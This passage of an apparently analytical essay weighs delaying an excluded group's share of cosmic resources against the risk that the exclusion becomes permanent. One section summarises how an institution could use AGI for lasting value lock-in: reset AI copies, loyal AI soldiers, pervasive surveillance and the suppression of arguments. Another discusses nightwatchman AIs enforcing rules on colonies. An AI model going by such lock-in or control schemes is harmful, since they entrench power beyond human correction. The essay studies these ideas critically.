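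Readers of the EA Forum post raised several doubts about lasting dominance. One argued that every country with the necessary technology would start growing immediately, since nobody would let a rival have a year's head start. Another suspected that growth on Earth would settle the contest before anyone got far in space. A third said that most of the technology doesn't exist, that nobody could develop it in secret, and that permanent control by one party is less likely because sending power between planets is difficult.

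These are good reasons to doubt that one country would beat another that was a few years behind. They don't help the wilderness group much, because the others have a 1,000-year head start. A swarm that doubles every five years grows a billionfold in 150 years, so a dozen rivals could divide all of the Sun's output among themselves long before they admitted anyone else. The group would then need their permission even to launch its ships, although the launch would use little energy. If six hours of the Sun's output can send probes to every reachable galaxy, sending them to a tenth of the galaxies would take about 36 minutes of output.

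Early claims may also not last. The essay *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that today's company shares will one day be exchangeable for moons and galaxies, because that idea assumes property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. If they don't, the early owners may lose control, but a reserved share may be lost too.

### The rule that exists now

Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

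People disagree about whether the ban applies to private owners as well as states, and whether it covers resources already removed from the ground, according to *Star Wars*, an essay from Common Wealth, a think tank that wants space to remain a commons. The essay says the ban was usually read as covering both, because private property depends on a state to guarantee it, but that companies and their allies are now trying to change this reading. American law already permits companies to mine asteroids. Forethought adds that nobody is seriously negotiating rules for large-scale expansion, presumably because the people who could do so think such expansion is extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

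Even on the strictest reading, the treaty would give the wilderness group little protection. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space, and a state can use up a star's fuel without owning the star. The ban on appropriation would also bar a state from claiming 2 billion galaxies on the group's behalf.

*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, another EA Forum post, suggests pushing for an international understanding that grabbing space resources is clearly illegal, or working out a better system before the present one collapses. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also calls for an early start on the legal framework for property in space. *How to Make the Future Better* more modestly proposes adding a clause to new space laws that bars anyone from traveling beyond the solar system, or claiming anything there, without international agreement.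 That clause would stop the others from setting out before they had discussed the wilderness group's share, though it wouldn't reserve anything for that group.

### Bargaining before anyone leaves

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought mostly imagines groups with different values bargaining before they settle space. They would trade options and other claims on resources nobody had reached yet. A reserved share would be such a claim, and the wilderness group would have good reason to secure it early.

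One reason is that the result of a negotiation depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. In the mathematician John Nash's standard solution, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. Suppose both sides value galaxies in proportion to their number and that, before launch, failed talks would lead to a war that destroyed 20 percent of the resources and left the others with the remaining 80 percent. A deal saves the 20 percent and Nash's solution splits it equally, so the wilderness group gets its 10 percent.

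A thousand years later, if nobody has reserved anything, the others hold all the galaxies and lose nothing when the talks fail. There is no gain to split, so the wilderness group gets nothing.

What people want may change too. According to Forethought, many people today could get most of what they care about from goods they would soon have enough of, so they would give up a claim on distant galaxies for little in return. Once they are very rich, their remaining wishes may be ones that no amount can satisfy, such as owning as many galaxies as possible. People also don't yet know what they will value after long reflection. They might be more willing to agree on a fair procedure now, while any of them could still end up with the unpopular view.

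In the example, the others have decided they were wrong to exclude the wilderness group, so they might return its share out of conscience, but Forethought's figures on billionaires give some reason to doubt this. If billionaires' $16 trillion earns 5 percent a year, they give away only about 6 percent of that income. As a share of what they spend, their giving is much higher, perhaps 20 to 50 percent. If galaxy owners gave away 6 percent to all causes combined, they would still owe the wilderness group a good deal.

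The groups could also agree that their first division will expire. Forethought recommends this wherever people lack the wisdom to make a final decision, and cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, reopened negotiations after five years and had a permanent agreement in force four years after that. The promise of renegotiation helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But a division of galaxies would be much harder to reopen if the people who held them no longer needed anything from the people who didn't.

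### Dividing the claim

A promise is easier to keep if it doesn't require anyone to give up something they are using. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered such an arrangement for *AI 2040*, its recommended scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post, the scenario's space supplement raises the possibility of releasing 10 percent of cosmic resources now, another 10 percent in a century and another 10 percent in a millennium. The wilderness group would be admitted just as the third portion became available. At least 70 percent would still be unallocated, so the others could provide its share from that without giving back any galaxies.

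The post proposes a version based on distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and each further 1,000-light-year shell later. No ship can cross more than one shell in 1,000 years, so the wilderness group would miss the decision about the innermost shell but could take part in the other 16.5 million or so.

A reader of the post points out that anyone could break the scheme by making copies of themselves. If each later portion were divided equally per person, the others would have 1,000 years to multiply, and the wilderness group's fair share might shrink from 10 percent to almost nothing. Fixing the group's percentage in advance would avoid the problem.

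The post also suggests forbidding people to sell, lease or borrow against their share. It cites post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold most of them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. A ban on sales could protect the wilderness group from a similar mistake. But it would also prevent trades that both sides wanted, such as one in which the group received a few extra galaxies in return for keeping animals out of half of its own.

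### Guarding galaxies from a distance

The groups would still need a way to enforce the agreement. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, an EA Forum post, argues that no government in the solar system could keep control of colonies beyond the nearest few stars for long. If that is right, the people who promised the wilderness group its share would soon have no power over the colonists who could take it.

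Punishing thieves afterwards wouldn't work well. Forethought points out that if someone seized a galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, and would probably rather strengthen their own defences than start a distant war. Ongoing trades have the same problem of slow detection. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each agree to use some of their resources as the other wishes. Andy cheats, and Earl keeps his side of the bargain for 2 million years before finding out.

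For this reason, the wilderness group should prefer whole galaxies to a tenth of what every galaxy produces. The groups could list those galaxies before launch, and anyone who sent a ship to one of them would be breaking the agreement.

Forethought proposes putting a "nightwatchman" on every probe. This superintelligent AI would hold overwhelming power in the new colony but let the inhabitants live more or less as they liked. It would stop them from launching any probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman and obey the rules on property. It would therefore stop an attempt to seize the wilderness group's galaxies before any ships left.

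Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how people might keep such a system faithful to its instructions by storing copies of the original AI in many places and periodically reloading it to check on its successors. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's military AI closely enough to confirm that it would obey.

Forethought suggests delaying launch until people have thought carefully about the nightwatchman's rules. If everyone waited 1,000 years for this, the wilderness group would lose 360 galaxies, the same number as if the others had launched and left its share unsettled. It also wouldn't have to trust anyone who already held its share.

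The proposal has serious risks. One fault in a shared design could affect every colony, while using many designs would raise the chance that at least one was flawed. The nightwatchmen would also have to watch their colonies closely. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

The rules also have to be neither too easy nor too hard to change, which is a particular problem for the wilderness group. The nightwatchmen must be able to accept an order from home to admit the group, but if they accept every order from home, the others can cancel its share. The groups could fix the reservation permanently and leave only the date of admission open. The wilderness group's galaxies would then be safe from everyone, but the others could postpone the date for ever.

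## When the postponement may never end

The other groups may intend to reconsider the wilderness group's claim but never do so, because that group might disappear first. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. A crusade between 1209 and 1229 killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. If a pope had decided in 1400 that the Cathars had been right, there would have been none left to readmit. A group can also disappear peacefully, if its members die, change their minds or raise children who don't share their views.

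The people in control might make their control permanent and lose interest in the question. Or civilisation might end while everyone is still deliberating.

The annual hazard, *h*, is the chance per year that something like this makes the exclusion permanent. It includes only dangers that early admission would have avoided. If a disaster would have destroyed the wilderness group's ships along with everyone else's, the group loses nothing by waiting. But a disaster on Earth couldn't stop ships that were already far from the solar system, so many disasters do count.

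If the hazard is the same every year, the chance that the group can still be admitted after *T* years is *e*^(−*hT*). The expected loss from waiting, as a fraction of the share, is then about

*kT* + 1 − *e*^(−*hT*).

The first term is the loss to the expansion of space, and the rest is the chance that the exclusion has become permanent. If the hazard of permanent exclusion is 0.1 percent a year and the wait lasts a century, the group loses about 9.5 percent of its share to the hazard. It loses about 0.0000018 percent to expansion, some five million times less.

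Nobody knows *h*, but it would have to be extraordinarily small to matter less than *k*. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. That is about one in a million per year, more than 5,000 times the rate at which galaxies pass out of reach, and the estimate excludes war, politics and new technology.

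### How an institution could keep its values

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the future as locked in when the range of likely outcomes shrinks a great deal after a period of serious uncertainty. This definition covers rulers who could change course whenever they liked but never will, while the common description of lock-in as a state that no one can change leaves them out. Such rulers could admit the wilderness group on any day of the next million years but never would, so the group would get nothing.

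Past regimes have fallen because other states invaded them, their leaders died, new technologies favoured different values, or their own soldiers and subjects turned on them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove these causes. An institution that wanted to keep its values for millions of years could proceed as follows:

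1. It stores its values in minds. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a technology they never saw, but an AI that understood the institution's goals, or a digital copy of one of its founders, could judge new cases. As with the nightwatchmen, the institution keeps copies in many places, and it repairs any that go wrong.
2. It guards against drift. AI systems have to learn in order to be useful, and learning might change their goals, so the institution often resets them. It takes difficult questions to fresh copies of the original mind, gives each copy a different account of the situation and compares the answers.
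3. It gives every essential job to loyal AI systems, including those of soldiers and police, so that it no longer depends on human supporters.
4. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons, founding a rival institution or escaping to uninhabited parts of space.

Copying is a very effective way to preserve information. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in any year, and the institution resets every copy to the majority value at the end of each year. With nine copies that fail independently, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million years. Surveillance needn't be expensive. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot.

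The greatest danger to the wilderness group is that such an institution might suppress arguments. If a philosophical argument kept changing the minds of its AI systems, the institution could train simpler systems to recognise that argument and keep everyone away from it. It could even stop philosophy altogether. If the best case for admitting the wilderness group were among the forbidden arguments, no one in power would hear it.

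These are claims about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They assume that people will learn to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and that a single "dominant institution" has no military or economic rival. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

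The same methods could protect the wilderness group. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution that can be changed only by a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. The groups could use such an institution to preserve their promise to reconsider. They could also store minds that understood the wilderness group's values, so that someone could still argue its case after its last member had died.

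### Will anyone do it?

MacAskill thinks that lasting control over the future is fairly likely to become possible this century, and that some people will then try to exercise it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he introduces "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use a short period of secure power to gain a longer one. A world government that is safe for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Even with a 5 percent chance of losing power in each period, it would have a 60 percent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to more than 10,000 years.

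Exclusion could also become permanent without a dictator. If people can choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they build, each generation may pass on its own morality. People may also be able to edit their own beliefs, and Forethought warns of social pressure to make oneself permanently abhor unpopular views. The other groups already find the wilderness group's plans abhorrent. If they made that feeling permanent to prove their good character, later inquiry could not change their minds.

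In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson accepts that AGI might be immortal but denies that immortality keeps values fixed. Cities, nations and firms have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change. He thinks MacAskill's scenario needs a single AI to become overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, which he considers unlikely. He adds that even a permanent ruler of Earth would eventually have to compete with grabby aliens.

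Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that no institution in history has been dominant in this sense, and that elections, separated powers and individual rights all exist partly to prevent such dominance. They see no obvious reason for a wide range of rival groups to create a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals might do so to make a compromise binding, by building AI systems that enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts and laws already allow commitments of varying strength and length, and that the rivals may not want one that lasts forever.

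Readers of MacAskill's own summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, raised other doubts. One argued that self-modification would speed up change, much as faster evolution would, and that people who locked in their values would lose to people who could still adapt. Another thought that colonies around different stars would drift apart because they couldn't stay in close contact. A reader of the EA Forum's copy, by contrast, argued that values change largely because technology, the economy and the population change, so values should change more slowly once those do.

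Even a leading proponent of the view that this may be the most important century in history has called lock-in one of its weak points. *Weak point in most important century* describes the original discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", with no detailed technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues have since written one, but it deals mainly with whether lock-in is feasible, so the doubt about how likely it is remains.

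These objections count against one set of values ruling everywhere forever, but much less would keep the wilderness group out. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles it can keep it. Forethought points out that the first division of space could then last indefinitely, even without a world government. Goldstein and Salib would expect trade to rearrange the holdings, as it did after Rockefeller's early dominance of oil, but a group that owns nothing has little to trade. The group might do better to hope that distant colonies' values diverge, since one colony could come to sympathise with it and give it some galaxies. Finnveden and colleagues think colonies could prevent this if they wanted to, by carrying the same stable values with them.

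A defender of waiting can't apply these doubts to only one kind of mistake. If nobody can lock anything in, wrongly excluding a value system is easier to undo, but so is wrongly including one, which weakens the reason for waiting. If star systems are easy to defend, both mistakes are harder to correct.

Goldstein and Salib do point to a safeguard that would take few resources. They argue that losers in a democracy accept defeat because they expect other chances to win, and that voting rights are hard to take away once people have them. The other groups could withhold galaxies from the wilderness group but let it vote. The vote would give it some power over the people who had promised to reconsider.

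### How small the hazard has to be

Suppose, as before, that the other groups are 90 percent sure about the wilderness group and that a wrongly granted share would do as much harm as a rightly granted one would do good. Suppose also that 1,000 years of inquiry is certain to settle the matter. The loss from expansion is too small to affect the result, so waiting is better when

0.9 × (1 − *e*^(−1000*h*)) < 0.1.

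The chance that the exclusion becomes permanent must therefore be below one in nine. If that risk is spread evenly over 1,000 years, the annual risk must be below about 0.012 percent, or one in 8,500.

If cosmic expansion is the only source of loss, the longest justified wait is about 650 million years. Adding a hazard of 0.1 percent a year cuts it to 118 years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

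| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the annual hazard is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.012% |
| The groups are 99 percent sure | 0.001% |
| The groups are 75 percent sure | 0.04% |
| The groups are 50 percent sure | Any hazard |
| The harm is half as large as the good | 0.006% |
| The harm is five times as large as the good | 0.08% |
| The harm is 10 times as large as the good | Any hazard |
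| The inquiry takes 100 years | 0.12% |
| The inquiry takes 10,000 years | 0.0012% |
| The inquiry has a one-in-ten chance of settling the matter | 0.0012% |

In the two rows marked "any hazard", the other groups don't expect admission to do more good than harm on present evidence. By their own estimate, they would lose nothing if the exclusion became permanent, so the hazard gives them no reason to hurry. The hazard matters only when they already think admission is probably worthwhile but want more certainty.

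MacAskill's figures suggest that the hazard could be well above most of these limits. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This doesn't imply a one-in-three chance of permanent exclusion, since events could also settle matters in the wilderness group's favour. A chance that high this century would make *h* about 0.4 percent and the longest justified wait 29 years.

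The hazard is unlikely to stay constant, though. Suppose the exclusion has a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent during the next century and almost none afterwards. The total risk stays below one in nine, so the groups could justify waiting 1,000 years, or 100,000. A much smaller hazard that never goes away would eventually add up to a greater risk. At 0.012 percent a year, the exclusion is more likely than not to be permanent after about 6,000 years.

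The last row of the table assumes that if the inquiry fails, the groups remain 90 percent sure and admit the wilderness group anyway. They have then run the risk for nothing, so a wait that will probably settle little is justified only if the hazard is no more than a tenth of the original.

An inquiry can also reach a verdict that isn't reliable enough to use. Suppose its verdicts are right 80 percent of the time and the verdict is against the wilderness group. Groups that started out 90 percent sure that the wilderness group deserves its share should still be 69 percent sure, and should therefore admit it. They could have skipped the inquiry, because neither verdict would have changed their decision. If wrongly admitting the group would do as much harm as rightly admitting it would do good, a verdict against it should change their decision only if the inquiry is more than 90 percent reliable.

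*The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay, argues that people are bad at philosophy, lack a workable moral framework and don't realise how incompetent they are. It calls for a long effort to correct these flaws but acknowledges that the effort might fail.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill propose a "long reflection" to do this kind of work while delay loses few resources. MacAskill imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, a period he considered almost nothing compared with the billions of years that might follow. In that time, cosmic expansion would put less than two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

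But delay loses little only when the hazard is low, so it matters that Ord's plan puts reducing existential risk first. For the groups in the example, 10,000 years of reflection would require a hazard below about 0.12 percent per century, counting every way the reflection itself could go wrong.

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, thinks a long reflection would be more dangerous than he expects its supporters to admit. He argues that many small choices by people and firms push in the same direction and can add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war, and any body with that much control would amount to a world government. He expects that people would grow used to a static society devoted to moral debate, and that many would come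 to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

He returns to this point in his review of MacAskill's book, arguing that a central power strong enough to organise the reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself lock in its values. In the book, MacAskill acknowledges a similar problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox": people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

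Hanson and another critic, Felix Stocker, argue that almost eliminating existential risk would itself require irreversible decisions about space, global government and changes to human minds. But the reflection was supposed to come before those decisions.

An enforced pause might also make the reflection worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an EA Forum essay, argues that false beliefs lead to losses in war, trade and engineering. Without those losses, ideas could spread because they are fun to hold or bring social approval. If the economy also stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, and moral argument would become a way of claiming resources. The wilderness group should worry about this, because everyone on the jury would get more galaxies by voting against it.

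The essay concedes that the long reflection may not rule out economic growth. Its main historical example, Japan's centuries of isolation, is only one case. It recommends reflecting while people settle space. That might produce better thinking, but the wilderness group would need a share reserved for it before the ships left.

Some defenders reply that a reflective society could allow even changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it kept seeking the truth and refused to do anything irreversible. Hanson doubts that this distinction helps, since almost anything short of extinction can be reversed if people will devote enough resources to reversing it.

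MacAskill suggests a more practical answer in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), which is to start with something much shorter, such as a one-month pause in developing the most advanced AI or a one-month convention to draft a constitution for a world with AGI. The participants could then decide whether they needed longer. They might need thousands of years, or AI advisers might help them finish within months. He concedes that a deliberate pause of centuries is not currently possible. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) now presents the long reflection as one of several proposals for putting society on track for a near-best future.

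Short pauses work well with this calculation because the groups needn't guess in advance how long the inquiry will take. In the break-even example, waiting another year is worthwhile if the chance of settling the matter in that year is more than eight times the annual hazard. If the hazard is 0.1 percent, that chance must be more than 0.8 percent. Once it falls below that level, the groups should stop waiting and admit the wilderness group.

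The postponements may not stop, however. A reader of MacAskill's post observed that a series of temporary constitutions, each longer than the last, looks much like gradual lock-in. Another reader thought that people who wanted rapid progress would oppose even a one-month pause if they expected it to be extended.

The groups could guard against endless renewal by reversing the default, so that the wilderness group receives its share on a fixed date unless a large majority votes to extend the wait. Hanson fears that inertia and small groups with a veto would keep a reflection going forever. Under this rule, they would help to end the exclusion. The rule would increase the risk of admitting the wilderness group by mistake, and it would work only if someone could enforce it when the date arrived.

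## Values for which time itself matters

A fixed admission date could guarantee that an excluded group eventually receives its galaxies. But for some groups, a share that arrives in 1,000 years would be worth almost nothing, even if every galaxy in it was still within reach.

The calculations so far have treated a loss of 1 percent of resources as a loss of 1 percent of value. That holds only for a group that doesn't care when good things happen and gets twice as much value from twice as many galaxies. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom says the waste is still a huge loss for people who discount later goods to some degree or see diminishing returns in part of what they value. But even a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, which is low by economists' standards, makes the yearly loss from delay far larger than expansion alone does.

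### People who are alive now

Suppose an excluded group cares only about people who already exist. It wants them to have long and very good lives, but sees no value in creating new people around distant stars. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view.

According to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), 63 million people died in 2025, out of a population of about 8.2 billion. That is nearly 0.8 percent, some 40 million times the fraction of galaxies lost to expansion each year. After a century, almost everyone alive today would be dead and unable to benefit from 2 billion galaxies.

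The delay is to blame only if an earlier start would have kept people alive. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that if nobody now living could survive long enough to use the galaxies, a person-affecting utilitarian's main reason to prevent extinction is that extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. But if medicine might let some people now alive live to see space settled, they could gain an enormous amount. People with this view then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, so speed matters much more to them than to someone who also counts future generations.

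Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to advanced AI. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful launch of superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

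(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so the risk could be as high as 97 percent. The same arithmetic would approve of killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* suggests treating the view as one component of a more plausible ethics, or as one voice in a "moral parliament".

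People can also wait for the risk to fall. Let *q* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom finds that the best delay is

(1/*r*) × ln[*q*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years. If it halves each year, they should wait just under four, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, they should launch at once, because too many of them would die for too little extra safety.

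The others face a similar choice when they investigate a group before admitting it. On the same assumptions, they can accept a loss of about 11 percent if they are 90 percent sure about the person-affecting group. At the present number of deaths, that allows only about 14 years of investigation.

They could make the wait much longer if they shared the medicine immediately and withheld only the galaxies. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, about 7 percent of the group would die during a century's wait, and the limit on the wait would rise to about 165 years. Without the medicine, even a short wait would permanently exclude the oldest and sickest, who, Bostrom notes, generally have the most to gain from an early launch.

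### Preferring good things sooner

A group may also care less about something simply because it happens later, which philosophers and economists call pure time preference. If the group discounts value at a yearly rate δ, waiting *T* years before its future begins multiplies the value of that future by *e*^(−δ*T*). At 1 percent a year, waiting a century removes about 63 percent of the value.

The next table uses rates from climate policy debates and from Bostrom's paper. The last column again assumes that the others are 90 percent sure.

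| Yearly discount rate | Value lost in a century | Longest justified wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Nicholas Stern) | 10% | 118 years |
| 1% | 63% | 12 years |
| 1.5% (William Nordhaus) | 78% | 8 years |
| 3% (Bostrom's medium rate) | 95% | 4 years |

The economist Stern rejects pure time preference, and his 0.1 percent discount rate represents the yearly chance of human extinction. The table shows what would happen if a group instead applied that rate as a pure time preference.

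Most of the group's loss from delay comes from going without resources near home in the next few centuries. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light would need about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, anything that happened there on arrival would count for less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of what it would count for today. The group could therefore sensibly trade all its distant galaxies for early resources near home, and patient groups should be glad to accept.

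For a group that discounts the future at 1 percent a year, a larger share later is a poor substitute for an earlier one. To make up for a century's delay, the others would have to give the group 2.7 times as much. If it was originally due a tenth of everything, even the entire affectable universe would make up for a delay of only about 230 years.

Many philosophers think a group with this preference is making a mistake. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, held that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, one life saved now would count for more than 20,000 lives saved in 1,000 years.

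Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, argues that the usual reasons for discounting are reasons to care about something other than time. Distant predictions are often less likely to come true, for instance, but then we should discount for probability. Our descendants may be richer and gain less from an extra pound, but some of them may be poor. If we discount by date, we treat a well-understood harm in the far future as trivial because other predictions about that period are doubtful. For the same reason, the risk that an exclusion becomes permanent belongs in the hazard *h*, and adding it to the discount rate as well would count it twice.

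Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, defends pure time preference on grounds of kinship. He cares more about his wife than about other people, but doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status. Similarly, people may care more about their children than about their great-grandchildren. This gives one person no reason to favour a stranger born in 2050 over a stranger born in 2150. But everyone now alive, deciding together, may favour the next generation over later ones, because it consists of their children and later generations are more distant relatives.

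Parfit had already objected that concern should level off, since we have little reason to favour the fifth generation over the sixth, and that kinship makes no difference when we inflict severe harm. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing and thinks special relationships clearly can affect the ethics of causing harm. Lloyd (2021) goes further in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, arguing that nearness in time by itself strengthens some duties, though he acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers dismiss the idea.

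The argument from kinship is harder to apply to the cosmos than to a parliament deciding how much to spend on its citizens' grandchildren, where it seems reasonable. Kinship weakens with each generation rather than each year, so if people lived for 1,400 years, a thousand-year wait might span very few generations. The argument also gives the wilderness group no reason to prefer an ecosystem this century to one in the next, because ecosystems are not anyone's descendants.

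Ramsey may have been less strict than his famous remark suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he describes seeing the world in perspective, with human beings in the foreground and the stars "as small as three-penny bits", and applies the same perspective to time.

A group whose discount rate is much higher for the near future than for the distant future may sincerely plan to do something next year, then put it off when next year comes. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to swim but won't step into the cold water. If the other groups discount in this way, they might set a date for admitting the wilderness group and postpone admission each time the date arrives, without ever deciding to exclude the group permanently.

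### When a little is nearly enough

For groups with limited appetites, lost galaxies matter much less than in the earlier calculations. Ramsey allowed for a maximum rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. Once a community has enough capital to reach it, more wealth does not increase its enjoyment.

Suppose one galaxy is enough for a group's Bliss, and the others have reserved 2 billion for it. Cosmic expansion would take more than 100 billion years to reduce that share to a single galaxy. In Ramsey's theory, the group would still lose something by reaching Bliss a year late, namely one year of the difference between Bliss and its present enjoyment. If it could live on its galaxy's smallest stars for 10 trillion years, that loss would be about one part in 10 trillion of the total, far smaller than the fraction of galaxies lost each year.

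Other groups might always want more but care less and less about each addition. A common way to model this is with a logarithm, so that every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value. Let the value of *R* stars be ln *R*, which sets the value of a single star at zero. Two billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each are then worth ln(2 × 10²⁰), or 46.7 units. If expansion removes a small fraction *kT* of the stars, the group loses *kT* units, and the loss as a fraction of its total value is

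*kT* / 46.7.

| What happens to the group's 2 billion galaxies | Value lost if it grows with resources | Value lost if returns are logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years of expansion | 0.000018% | 0.0000004% |
| A billion years of expansion | 16.6% | 0.4% |
| Half are lost | 50% | 1.5% |
| 99 percent are lost | 99% | 10% |
| All but one are lost | Almost 100% | 46% |

The percentages depend on where the group sets the zero of its scale. If it chose one galaxy instead of one star, losing half its share would reduce the value by 3.2 percent. On either scale, the group could still keep most of the value after losing most of its share.

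But the group would lose much more by getting nothing. If a single star is assigned zero value, a tenth of the group's share would still give it 95 percent of the value of the full share. If waiting carries a 10 percent risk of permanent exclusion, the group should prefer a tenth of its galaxies now to a promise of all of them later.

The others might prefer that too. If the harm from admitting the group by mistake grows in proportion to its galaxies, a tenth of the share causes only a tenth of the harm. A single galaxy would provide more than half the value with one two-billionth of the harm. The others should usually offer a group like this a small share at once, instead of choosing between full admission and none, provided the group couldn't use it to make threats.

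It is uncertain how many appetites would stay limited. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he thinks advanced technology could offer new ways to turn resources into wellbeing, by lengthening lives and expanding minds, and that these might not have sharply diminishing returns.

Bostrom raises the same question about years of life in his later paper. Few people with 40 years left would accept a coin toss that would either double those years or kill them immediately, which suggests that the second 40 years seem less valuable than the first. He models this with a mild curve from health economics research, by which a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. The highest acceptable risk in his simple example therefore falls from 97 to about 93 percent.

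He rejects the stronger view that a person is like a cup that is full at about 70. People may be reacting to the illness and loneliness that old age now often brings. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### What a galaxy can't replace

Some groups value particular things that already exist. Imagine a religious tradition that reveres the planet Mercury, wants people to leave it alone, and would not accept any number of other planets in its place. If other groups carry out Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year plan to dismantle Mercury while the tradition waits for admission, the tradition loses everything it cared about before a hundred or so galaxies have passed out of reach.

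The same is true of anything whose value depends on an unbroken history. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued, in a proposal described in the same issue as Parfit's essay, that people value science, political causes and monuments partly as contributions to a world that will outlast them. Those things keep their value only if people protect them and pass them on. A community that kept its language and rituals alive for 3,000 years might not see it as a continuation if strangers rebuilt both from an archive a thousand years after the last speaker died.

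A role in founding decisions is also hard to restore later. If the other groups write the first constitution for space without the wilderness group, they can later invite it to amend that constitution or even help write a new one, but they can't make it one of the founders. That may not matter if the group mainly wants more wild ecosystems, but if it wants to help decide how humanity enters the cosmos, the invitation comes too late.

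These losses can be total after a few decades, but preventing them may not require a share of the cosmos. The other groups could protect Mercury, support the living community and give the excluded group a seat at the convention while they continue to argue about how to divide the galaxies.

### Whether exclusion is itself a wrong

One might object that excluding people wrongs them even if they lose no resources. Someone who spends 10 years in prison for a crime they didn't commit may receive generous compensation, but something bad still happened to them. Similarly, the members of the wilderness group could say that the others treated them as unfit to share in humanity's future, and that receiving 2 billion galaxies doesn't undo that treatment.

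Compensation also has to reach the people who were excluded. If the exclusion lasts 1,000 years and nobody extends human life, they will be long dead, and their successors will receive the galaxies. Parfit makes a related point about policies that might cause genetic deformities. Money set aside now can grow, so compensation for a deformity in 20 years takes a smaller sum today. That is a reason for less concern only if someone will actually pay. Likewise, people can't excuse an exclusion by pointing out that they could compensate for it.

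Those who favour waiting can reply that they are protecting the animals that would live in the wilderness group's galaxies. A doctor who quarantines a traveller on good evidence doesn't necessarily wrong the traveller if the test later comes back negative, although the traveller may be owed an apology and lost wages. On this view, excluding the group wrongs it only if it is done carelessly, dishonestly or for longer than necessary.

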